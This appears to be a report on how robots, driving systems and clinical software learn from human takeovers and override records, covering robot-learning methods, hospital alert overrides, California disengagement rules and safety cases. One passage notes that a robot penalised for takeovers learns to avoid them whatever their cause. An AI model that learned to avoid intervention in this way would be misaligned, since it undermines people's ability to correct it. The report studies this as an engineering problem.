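Expert Intervention Learning did so badly on the motorway because it assumes that people take over promptly. Zhu and colleagues tried labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, and also labelling most of them as good. Both worked poorly, which suggests that the 30 steps usually include both good and bad ones. In the cyclist example, the car's steering between seconds 7 and 10 may have been perfect while its speed was wrong.

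### Takeovers as rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to say when an error began. RLIF (Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person intervenes and no reward otherwise. The robot records both its own steps and the person's, and uses them to update its estimate of each action's value. Luo and colleagues found that RLIF did better than DAgger-style copying, especially when the people intervening were not experts.

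The penalty for a takeover also counts against earlier moments, but by less the earlier they are, because later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose each step reduces the value of later rewards by 1%. With ten steps a second, a penalty of 1 at second 10 counts as 0.74 at second 7 and 0.37 at second 0. After a single drive, the method therefore penalizes good driving too. Correcting this requires many drives. If nearly every drive that reaches the situation at second 7 ends in a takeover, but only one in ten that pass through the situation at second 0 does, the average penalty is about 0.7 for the later situation and 0.04 for the earlier one.

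A robot trained this way learns to avoid takeovers whatever their cause, which is the bias that safe interruptibility is meant to remove. The method therefore works best where people take over only because of errors.

HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2025, rewards the robot for completing the task instead. It stores the person's corrections twice, once with the initial demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience, and trains on a mixture of the two collections. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success on several real manipulation tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. This training takes a lot of human work. In a comparison on five tasks, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that a person controlled the robot for 54% of the steps during HIL-SERL's training.

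### How good the corrections are

All the methods that copy people's corrections assume the corrections are good. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this by having eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained after any action.

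The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from finishing when the person handed back control than when they had taken it. On average, an action during a takeover left 3.16 times as many steps to go as the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for an action in an ordinary demonstration.

These figures probably understate how well people performed. The expert policy is the standard for good performance, so a person who grasps an object from the left may score badly because the policy grasps from the right. The participants also used a simplified controller that could not rotate the gripper. But the gap between corrections and demonstrations makes sense, since someone who takes over has to start from a bad situation that the robot created.

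Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people intervened after the robot had made no progress for a while, or had lost some. The quality of the robot's current action hardly distinguished the moments when people took over from those when they didn't. RLIF's simulated supervisors, by contrast, reacted to single bad actions. *MILE* (2025), by Korkmaz and Biyik, had modelled a supervisor who takes over after predicting that the robot may fail.

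A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of takeovers in data it had not seen, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. But only 17.5% of the first model's takeover predictions were correct, compared with 8.4% for random guessing, so it is still hard to predict when people will take over.

Researchers often test training methods on simulated supervisors, and the choice of supervisor can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by how well they worked with real people. Of the simulated supervisors, only the one that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking. The one that reacted to bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was with real people. Six methods is a small sample, but a developer who tests only with an ideal supervisor could easily pick the wrong method.

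Q-OIL, the study's method, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the robot's reward for finishing the task, given for the actions a person took during a takeover. Takeovers become rarer as the robot improves, so the bonus gradually matters less.

If being corrected brings a bonus, the actions that provoked the correction start to look valuable, and the robot may learn to get stuck. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of each action's value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's behaviour. The other counts only the task reward, and Q-OIL uses it to value later steps, so the bonus can't raise the value of the steps before the takeover. In simulation, a version with a single estimate performed worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL stayed stable over a fiftyfold range of bonus sizes.

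Four people then tried six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL learned fastest, HG-DAgger made some progress, and RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real robot arm, with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. However, most methods, including HG-DAgger, did well with a simulated supervisor who never failed. Copying corrections is fine if they are excellent, but developers should measure their quality first.

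### Taking over a humanoid

Corrections are even worse when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, trained a humanoid robot with dexterous hands to erase a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. When a supervisor saw a failure coming, the robot paused. An operator wearing a headset then matched the robot's pose as closely as possible and controlled its whole body by moving their own.

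Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or took time to get used to the robot's position. *ROVE* therefore divides each recording into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator settles in, and a recovery stage in which the task moves forward again. Drivers also need a few seconds to settle in after their first input.

HG-DAgger imitates the whole override, including the adaptation stage. On both tasks, its policy did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had.

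*ROVE* trains a separate network to estimate how well the task is going. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 500. The end of the adaptation stage also carries a 500-point penalty, so the network learns to rate both the robot's failing attempt and the operator's fumbling as leading to failure. *ROVE* then labels the most promising 30% of the recorded actions as good and the rest as bad. The robot's policy trains on all the actions with these labels, so it can favour the good ones when it works alone.

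Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. The researchers also moved the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery. With otherwise identical settings, success on the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. That fits the explanation, but it is a difference of only three trials out of 20.

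The cyclist example needs a similar boundary at the other end. If the driver stamps on the brake at second 10, swerves, and has the car under control by second 12, the system shouldn't copy those two seconds either, so the part of a takeover worth copying may be quite short.

### A small correction on top of a fixed policy

Retraining a large policy after every batch of takeovers is slow and can damage skills the policy already had. Some methods therefore keep the policy fixed and train a small network to add a correction, called a residual, to its output.

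Suppose the large policy wants to move a plug 10 millimetres to the right, and the operator takes over and moves it 7. The label for that moment is 7 − 10 = −3 millimetres. The small network learns to predict this number from the camera images and the robot's position. From then on, the robot carries out the policy's action plus the predicted correction.

Earlier methods differ mainly in what they record. TRANSIC records the difference between the robot's state before and after the whole takeover. CR-DAgger records the force the operator applies when pushing against a compliant arm. Both update the learned correction in batches between deployments. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the correction after every episode, while the operator is still working.

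Guo and colleagues prove that it is a mistake to give the small network the large policy's action as an input. The small network is trained to predict the operator's action minus the policy's action. If it receives the policy's action, it can subtract it exactly, so it has to learn the operator's complete action from a few takeovers. The policy's action then cancels out when the correction is added, and the policy's skill is lost. In a simulated task of sticking a soft pad onto a target, the large policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials alone and 95.0% with the correction. When the small network also received the policy's action, success dropped to 40.0%.

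The operator's speed also caused a problem, because people slow down near a target and a network that copies their pace moves the robot too slowly. Guo and colleagues therefore use the operator's path but the policy's step length. Without that adjustment, the success rate was 77.5%.

The large policy succeeded in 3 of 30 trials on a real robot that plugged connectors into a power strip. After two hours of takeovers, the corrected version succeeded in 16. The policy succeeded in 6 when retrained with HG-DAgger on the same two hours, and HIL-SERL succeeded in 1. Teegavarapu and colleagues also tried Q-OIL as a correction to a fixed policy. With it, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials. A correction trained by copying and ordinary rewards never succeeded.

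Guo and colleagues' method treats the robot's action as acceptable whenever nobody intervenes, and trains the small network to keep doing what it did. The weakness is that this includes the seconds before a takeover. These samples carry less weight, and the harm may be slight with a slow arm and an attentive operator. In the cyclist example, though, the method would train the network to keep the correction off from second 7 to second 10, when the car needs it most.

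Users can't retrain some models because they can reach them only through the developer's interface. For GPT-6 Astra, Guo and colleagues wrote into the next prompt where the operator had taken over and handed back control. After two or three takeovers for the same kind of failure, the model mostly stopped repeating it. In simulation, its success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.6% at putting a mug into a microwave, and from 0% to 50% at attaching a camera to a tripod. The method takes almost no setup, but it doesn't change the model itself, so the correction is lost once the text leaves the prompt.

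### Software that takes over

A person who supervises a learning robot has to watch it constantly, so several groups have tried to automate part of the supervision. Lin and colleagues built an agent that chooses among three ways to control a robot arm: the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program of ready-made movements for the task. The agent learns which choice works best in each situation and receives a small penalty for using help. It must occasionally let the policy run without help, because otherwise it might never detect that the policy has improved.

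Recordings of this help, whether or not it succeeded, go into the same collections that HIL-SERL uses for human corrections, and the policy learns from them in the same way. Across the five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. The final policies succeeded in 89.67% of trials, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL.

The robot still got help in 56.04% of steps, though, nearly all of it from software. Success fell to zero on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the program of ready-made movements. Such a program has to suit the task, so part of the supervisor's work has become programming. That is still worthwhile for a factory that will run the same task for months. People could also still take over for safety, mostly early in training.

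*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) keeps the human corrections but automates the decision about when to make them. The system stores camera views and robot actions from successful runs. During a new run, it looks for stored moments that resemble the current view and compares the actions taken then with the robot's next planned movements. If either the view or the plan fails to match twice in a row, the operator gets control. The policy keeps planning in the background and regains control once its plans match again. Only the operator's part of the successful runs goes into the training data.

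The table shows average results for seven tasks with a two-armed robot. The times are what each method needed per task in addition to the initial demonstrations.

| Training data | Success | Extra operator time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Takeovers timed by the operator, two rounds | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Takeovers timed by the system, two rounds | 80.0% | 123 s |

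Takeovers beat extra demonstrations with much less recorded data, whether the system or the operator chose the timing. This is good evidence that a second of correction teaches a policy more than a second of further successful demonstration. Tang and Zhi think the system's timing helped because people keep control for too long and add samples of things the policy can already do. But operators who chose their own timing got slightly better results at folding a towel and passing an object between the robot's hands.

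In each of these comparisons, the group that proposed the winning method also ran the tests, and a competing method's result can depend heavily on how long it trains. HIL-SERL reached 83.67% in the tests by Lin and colleagues but 3.3% in those by Guo and colleagues, which used different tasks and different amounts of experience. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the findings that several groups share, especially that copying takeovers uncritically can go wrong.

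A robot arm can also stop and wait until its operator is ready, so these results are weak evidence about cars. A car that hands over control when its plan stops matching its memory is issuing a transition demand, and drivers take time to respond to one.

Takeovers also provide different information when a monitor decides their timing. A person who steps in unprompted may have noticed something the system missed, such as a cyclist, whereas a monitor calls the person in when the system already has a sign that something is wrong. A monitor that compares the present with past successes can miss a failure that resembles one of them, and if people have stopped watching because they rely on the monitor, nobody will record that failure. Developers who use such a monitor should log whether the person or the monitor started each takeover, and should still have people watch some runs without the monitor.

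## How organisations turn override records into changes

Engineers who train a robot arm can usually watch every takeover themselves. A hospital or taxi company has to work from records because it collects thousands of overrides, often from people its engineers never meet. Its staff must decide which overrides matter, estimate what would have happened without them, choose a fix and check that it hasn't broken something else.

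### What to record

Take the driver who braked for the cyclist at second 10, three seconds too late. A useful record would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Car at 72 km/h, cyclist 30 metres ahead at 18 km/h, another car close behind |
| System state | Software version, whether it had detected the cyclist, the speeds it planned for the next few seconds |
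| Human action | Driver braked without a request from the car, at 3.75 m/s² for four seconds |
| Stated reason | "Didn't think it had seen the bike" |
| Outcome | No contact, and the driver switched the system back on 20 seconds later |

The car can capture the seconds before an override only if it records continuously and overwrites old data. The California DMV may ask companies that test self-driving cars for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure. That would cover the three seconds of bad driving here.

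The outcome of an override sometimes isn't known for days. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they chose a reason saying they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. Those doctors were postponing a decision rather than rejecting the advice, and only the patients' later records can show whether they followed through.

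### Why reasons are worth collecting

Hospitals have collected reasons for overrides for many years. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors' average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts who checked the overrides judged from 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%.

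A high override rate doesn't show whether the doctors or the warnings are at fault. All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects, so the warnings aren't always to blame.

Doctors' comments can help settle the question. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher reading override records noticed that some comments sounded angry. A clinician replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" to an alert that a patient with heart disease was not taking a beta blocker. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug list put it in a separate class that the rule didn't check. Another alert called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, even those using it only as eye drops.

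In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues checked all 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments, comparing a sample of the comments with the patients' charts. They found 62 rules were broken, meaning at least one alert had contradicted the rule's own logic. Another 13 did not account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules were 27% of all those in use, and the true share is probably higher, because 162 rules had too few comments to examine.

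Counting comments was a poor way to find faulty rules. Of the 20 rules that drew comments most often, only 8 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected by chance. A search for angry words and punctuation found 16 faulty rules in its top 20, and a statistical classifier trained on labelled comments found 17. The hospital group didn't think the classifier was worth the extra work. It started emailing each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

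Reading every comment is harder at a hospital like Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Liu, McCoy and colleagues counted 85,886 in one year (*Why do users override alerts?*, 2024). They had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated its summaries as more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about as accurate. Current models would probably do better. But a summary of common complaints can leave out the single comment about eye drops that exposes the fault, so software should also check unusual comments against the patient's chart.

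People also have to be willing to give a reason for overriding. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision, for another 43.3%. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". A hospital would probably learn more by asking for a reason for one override in fifty and showing staff what it changed as a result.

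### Sorting by severity and cause

In September 2025 a team from the Technical University of Munich tested a self-driving Volkswagen van over 236 kilometres of public road. A safety driver or remote operator took control 30 times, about once every eight kilometres. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, sorted these interventions into five levels:

- Critical: without the intervention, an accident was highly probable.
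- Precautionary: the van misbehaved for a moment but would probably have recovered by itself.
- Regulatory: the van was about to break a traffic rule without putting anyone in immediate danger.
- Deadlock: the van stopped safely but could not find a way to continue.
- False positive: the van was driving safely and legally.

They also assigned each intervention a main cause. Twelve came from perception errors, eight from planning, three from hardware and one from a positioning fault. They attributed the other six to overcautious safety drivers.

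Sorting by severity matters because the most common faults may not be the most dangerous. The van got stuck six times behind vehicles parked in its lane, which mostly caused delays. The connection between the software and the vehicle failed only three times, but two of those failures happened while the van was steering and nearly sent it into the edge of the road.

Seegert and colleagues conclude that the six false positives show a lack of trust, but that distrust looks reasonable. Five of the six happened as the van approached an object. On eight other occasions the van lost track of an object that was still there, and in one case it accelerated towards a bus in front of it. A driver who knows the van does this has good reason to brake early, even if the van has detected the next object. An expert assigned the labels afterwards from recordings, without the drivers' comments, and the team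 recommends adding short notes or interviews in future.

### Replaying what would have happened

Whether an override was unnecessary depends on what would have happened without it. To test this, engineers can load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the driver's braking and let the software keep driving.

Suppose the car in the cyclist example would have braked by itself at 6 m/s², and the only unknown is when it would have started:

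| Car starts braking | Gap at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second 10 | 30 m | Matches the cyclist's speed with 11 m to spare |
| Second 10.5 | 22.5 m | Matches the cyclist's speed with 4 m to spare |
| Second 11 | 15 m | Hits the cyclist, closing at 24 km/h |
| Never | none | Hits the cyclist, closing at 54 km/h |

A single simulated replay is weak evidence of whether the driver needed to brake, because a half-second difference in timing can change the outcome from no harm to a serious injury. Engineers should run the scene many times without the driver's braking, using slightly different sensor readings and reaction times, and report how often it ends in a crash.

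A replay also becomes less reliable the longer it runs. In the recording, the car behind slows down because the driver in front braked. The replay leaves out that braking, so the engineers have to replace the recorded car behind with a model of how its driver would have behaved. They also have to model the cyclist, who might have heard the car and moved over. If a company's simulated cyclists always move over in time, the company will conclude that its drivers intervene too much.

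When a mistake costs only money, a company can test the value of overrides by ignoring some of them, which would be irresponsible with a brake pedal. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at the fashion retailer Zalando, where staff could change the prices an algorithm had set. Across 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the staff's proposed changes and compared the results with those for similar changes that went ahead. To limit the risk, they chose only changes that were forecast to do worse than others, so the experiment couldn't measure the value of the staff's best ideas.

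### Choosing a repair and checking it

An organisation can respond to an override by retraining the model, correcting a rule, changing what people see or restricting where the system operates. The van that lost track of a bus probably needs better training data. Its deadlocks behind parked vehicles are harder to fix than they look, because a rule such as "drive round anything that has stood still for ten seconds" could also make it wrongly overtake a vehicle waiting at a red light. In another case the van turned left across the path of an oncoming car hidden behind a bus. Until the software can allow for hidden vehicles, the team could keep the van away from that turn.

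Sometimes an alert gives sound advice at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic and found that eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode the most frequent one, a prompt to verify which medicines a patient took at home, 99% of the time. According to the clinic's experts, it appeared when physicians opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished with it. Showing this alert later could therefore help much more than making it more accurate.

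The cause may also lie outside the software. In April 2023, overrides of the clinic's alert about isolating infectious patients suddenly became much more frequent. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. An engineer who looked only at the override log could have missed the policy change and kept looking for a bug.

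A repair should change the outcome in cases that people rightly overrode, without changing it in cases that the system handled well. Herrmann suggests that the plant operator who wants a higher alarm threshold for her pumps can check the second requirement herself, by testing whether the system would still have given past warnings that proved correct if the new threshold had been in place.

One of the Boston repairs shows why this is necessary. The alert concerned patients on digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. It was meant to appear if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it for 90 days. But it also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (damaged blood cells had spoiled the sample) instead of a number. The team changed the rule so that only a number below 3.0 would trigger it, and alerts fell from 977 a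 week to 474.

Much of that was probably a success, but if the new rule works exactly as Aaron and colleagues describe, it no longer triggers for patients with no recent test, and some of the missing alerts may have been useful. Clinicians are unlikely to report this, because they can't override a warning that never appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that missing alerts are particularly difficult to detect, and that faults often last a long time. The causes they list include software upgrades and accidental edits to rules, so a repair to one alert can easily disable another.

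### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California had a much simpler public measure. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report their disengagements, and journalists and researchers compared the companies by miles driven per disengagement. The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated driving after a detected failure, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

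Companies had to decide for themselves when safety required a disengagement. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes an analysis in which drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. It's unclear how many of those met the definition. Even the regulator later described the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than its wording.

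*Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) analysed the reports, and Seegert and colleagues cite it among the critiques of inconsistent reporting. The companies also drove on different roads. Testing on an empty suburban street at noon produces fewer disengagements than testing in central San Francisco in the rain, whatever the software's quality. Seegert and colleagues cite research that found rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that range must reflect real differences between cars, but nobody could tell how much.

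Publishing the figure also gave companies a reason to intervene less. Suppose two companies test the same car for 10,000 kilometres and each meets 100 worrying situations, 10 of which will end in a crash if nobody intervenes. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, so it reports 100 disengagements and has no crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over 20 times, catch nine of the ten dangerous situations and crash in the tenth, yet the company's published record looks five times better than the first company's.

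Disengagement counts are useful within a company that keeps its routes, drivers and instructions the same, though they are a bad way to rank companies. For example, a cluster of takeovers at one junction is a good reason to look at that junction.

California approved new rules in April 2026 that drop the old reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that commenters had pushed for a narrower measure to avoid reporting routine events. Companies must now report each case in which a test driver took over because of a system failure, and describe the cause in plain language. They must do so whatever their simulations predict would have happened, which is sensible because simulated cyclists may be more cooperative than real ones.

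The rules also require companies to report monthly on test miles, driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking. A braking event counts if the automated system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must name the object that triggered the braking, or state that the car recognised none. The threshold is an improvement because it is the same for every company and doesn't depend on how nervous or patient the test driver is.

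The new definition of a failure is narrower, covering only a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". If a car fails to detect one cyclist, its driver brakes, and the car then drives without a problem for the rest of the day, a company could argue that there was no such failure. The automated system didn't brake either, so there may be no braking event to report. A very informative override could then be missing from both reports.

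### Whose overrides to learn from

Even an accurate record doesn't show whether the person was right to override the system. In warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed them down. Sometimes the packers had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. In other cases they couldn't or wouldn't follow a complicated instruction exactly.

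The researchers trained a program to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the program flagged, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The fall in packing time is the better evidence of improvement, because packers have less reason to switch if the instructions already allow for a larger box.

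This approach doesn't require deciding whether the person or the system was right. A packing plan that fits perfectly on a computer is bad if a person can't carry it out quickly.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether merchants at a car-parts retailer should be able to override the software that helped decide what to stock. The merchants' overrides reduced profit overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but the software did better on mature and declining products. This is probably because new products have a short sales history, which gives the software little data, while a merchant may know which car models will soon need the part. The retailer would do best to let merchants override the software for new products and ask for a stronger reason for old ones.

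How useful an override record is depends on the person who made the override as well as on the product. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Training the algorithm to imitate the average override would therefore make it worse, but training it on the best judges' overrides might improve it.

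Identifying those judges is difficult because a court learns whether someone would have reoffended on bail only if it releases them. Overrides in other fields have the same problem. An operator who rejects a warning and keeps a pump running eventually learns whether the warning was right, but if she replaces the pump, she may never find out how long the old one would have lasted.

### What the records leave out

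An override log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. A company can estimate the rest by having a second person review a random sample of ordinary driving without knowing where the driver intervened. Suppose the reviewer finds 30 real errors and the driver overrode 12 of them. The driver seems to catch about 40% of errors, so if the log for the same stretches contains 40 genuine errors, the true total is about 100:

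estimated total = errors the driver caught × errors the reviewer found / errors both found

Here that is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two people miss errors independently, but some things, such as a cyclist in dark clothes, are hard for both to see. The real total is therefore probably higher, but even a low estimate is more informative than the log alone.

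The log also overrepresents people who override often. If 5 drivers out of 200 produce half of all overrides, a model trained on the raw log will learn as much from those 5 as from the other 195. Developers can limit how much each person contributes, or count how many different people object to the same behaviour. Neither method helps with users who have given up and switched the system off, so a company should contact some of them too.

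Each update changes people's behaviour along with the software. Suppose a new version keeps a larger distance from cyclists, and overrides fall by a third. The car may be better, or its drivers may have relaxed and stopped watching. A rise can also have more than one explanation. DEKRA reports a slight increase in manual disengagements over the period it covers, and its expert Thomas Wagner suggests that drivers either trusted the technology less or understood its limits better.

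Releasing an update to a random half of the fleet rules out other explanations for a change in the override rate, such as the weather or a new policy. But drivers with the new version may pay less attention than the others, so the company should also compare measures that don't depend on a person stepping in, such as hard braking and the smallest gap to a cyclist.

### The people in the records

A detailed override log also records how people work. It can show how often a nurse rejects alerts, where a driver was looking and how long a packer spent on each box. An employer could use it to discipline staff, and many workers would reasonably object to that.

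California's rules give test drivers and remote staff little privacy protection. Companies must tell members of the public who ride in their driverless test cars what personal information they collect and how they will use it. But the definition of personal information covers only information about owners, lessees and passengers, and excludes data the car needs to drive safely. Reports of system failures must also include the time and the location to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, or about ten metres. The driver's name isn't required, but anyone with the work schedule could find it out.

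Employers can reply that they can't repair faults they don't know about, and that drivers are safer if the car stops losing track of buses. That justifies saving the half minute around an override, but not keeping a video of the whole shift or letting a manager browse it. Removing names helps protect drivers' privacy, although the study of judges suggests that a company sometimes needs to know which overrides came from the same person. The company can give each person a code and have a separate team keep the list that matches codes to names.

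Organisations do best to promise that ordinary overrides won't count against anyone, because punishment makes the records unreliable. A test driver who expects trouble for intervening too often will wait longer before braking, and a nurse who has to justify every override will pick whichever reason draws the fewest questions. American aviation has used a workable compromise for decades. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

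The promise can't cover every case. Uber needed to know, ideally weeks before the crash in Tempe, that its operator was looking at a phone. Employers should therefore agree with staff in advance on a short list of serious cases in which someone may look up a name, and leave all other cases to the engineers.

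## Overrides in the safety case

Engineers can use override records to support a safety case as well as to repair a system. A safety case begins with a top claim, such as that a car is acceptably safe on country roads in daylight. Engineers then list the hazards that could make the claim false and argue that a safeguard keeps the risk from each one low. The safeguard may be a second sensor, a speed limit or, as is often the case in a car with a driver, the driver.

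In 2022 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building such arguments for autonomous systems, called SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments). Developers define where and how the system will operate, look for scenarios in which its decisions could be dangerous, and describe how it must behave to stay safe. They turn that description into requirements, design the system to meet them, plan for failures and for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. Each of the method's eight stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

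An override can enter at several of these stages. For example, a car built for clear weather may encounter fog, and its developers have to explain how it will reach a safe state. If they rely on the driver to take over, they need to show that drivers do take over in fog.

### One branch of the argument

Suppose the maker of a level 2 car is writing the part of its safety case that deals with cyclists. The branch runs from the general to the particular:

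- Top claim: the car is acceptably safe for licensed drivers on country roads in daylight.
- Hazard: the software fails to detect a cyclist ahead, and the car keeps its speed.
- Claim about the driver: in at least nine out of ten such cases, the driver brakes in time to avoid a collision.

The claim about the driver holds only if four steps succeed in turn. Each step needs its own evidence, all of which is open to doubt.

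| Step | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The driver notices that the car isn't slowing | Gaze recordings from ordinary trips | The drivers had owned the car for a week and may watch less after a year |
| The driver decides to brake | Surprise trials on a test track | Each cyclist the car handles well makes the driver more willing to wait |
| The driver brakes early enough | Reaction times from the same trials, including the slowest | The participants were rested and the road was dry |
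| The brake pedal overrides the car's speed control | Tests in which engineers introduce faults on purpose | A later software update changes the control arbitration |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. An example would be a video of a driver looking at a phone while the car closes on a cyclist. Others make the evidence for a claim worthless without showing that the claim is false. Suppose the company's log contains 4,000 cases of drivers braking behind cyclists. In nearly all of them the car had probably detected the cyclist and was about to slow down anyway, so the log is very little evidence of what drivers do when the car has missed one.

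The company can answer a defeater by gathering better evidence, weakening the claim, or changing the car. For example, if the defeater is that drivers watch the road less after a year, the company could repeat the gaze study with experienced owners, lower its claim to success in seven cases out of ten, or add a second sensor that detects cyclists independently.

### How much credit the standards allow

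The nine-in-ten figure matches a boundary in ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous faults in a car's electronics. Part 3 rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in situations where the fault would matter, and whether the driver or other people could avoid the harm (controllability). Together, these ratings set an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The table shows how the controllability class affects the level for a fault that could kill someone in an everyday situation.

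| Controllability class | People who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Fewer than 90% | D |

Another class, C0, covers faults that people can control in general, such as a radio that suddenly gets louder. These faults need no integrity level.

Moving from C3 to C2 is valuable to a manufacturer. The standard's suggested limit is 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation at level D and 100 at level C. The manufacturer can therefore use hardware that fails ten times as often if it can show that nine drivers in ten would cope.

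ISO 26262's guidance on controllability assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law. That was reasonable for a fault in an ordinary car, whose driver is already steering. A driver who has watched a car steer itself for an hour may meet all three conditions and still react too late. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If the electronics work correctly but the software cannot recognise a cyclist towing a trailer, the applicable standard is its companion, ISO 21448, which also covers whether people can control the hazard.

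If nobody is at the wheel, the safety case cannot rely on a driver to intervene, and remote assistance is too slow to take the driver's place in an emergency.

Chemical engineers similarly count human action as a safeguard, but under stricter conditions. They often use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the risk reductions from independent safeguards. A tank might have a control system that holds the pressure steady, an alarm that tells an operator to close a valve, and a relief valve that opens by itself. Analysts usually credit the operator with at most a tenfold risk reduction, equivalent to failing one time in ten. Even this credit requires a clear alarm, a simple written procedure and enough time to respond, often at least ten minutes.

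The operator also has to be independent of whatever caused the hazard. If the control system that failed is also the one that should have sounded the alarm, the safety case can't credit the operator with reducing the risk. Most alarms come from ordinary control systems, and IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, limits such a system to a tenfold risk reduction when it is used as a safeguard. The British alarm guide EEMUA 191 allows larger claims for alarms built to safety standards, but advises against ever claiming more than a hundredfold reduction for an operator.

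A trained operator with a written procedure and ten minutes to act is credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten. A car company needs very good evidence to claim the same reduction for an ordinary driver with three seconds to act.

### Multiplying the steps

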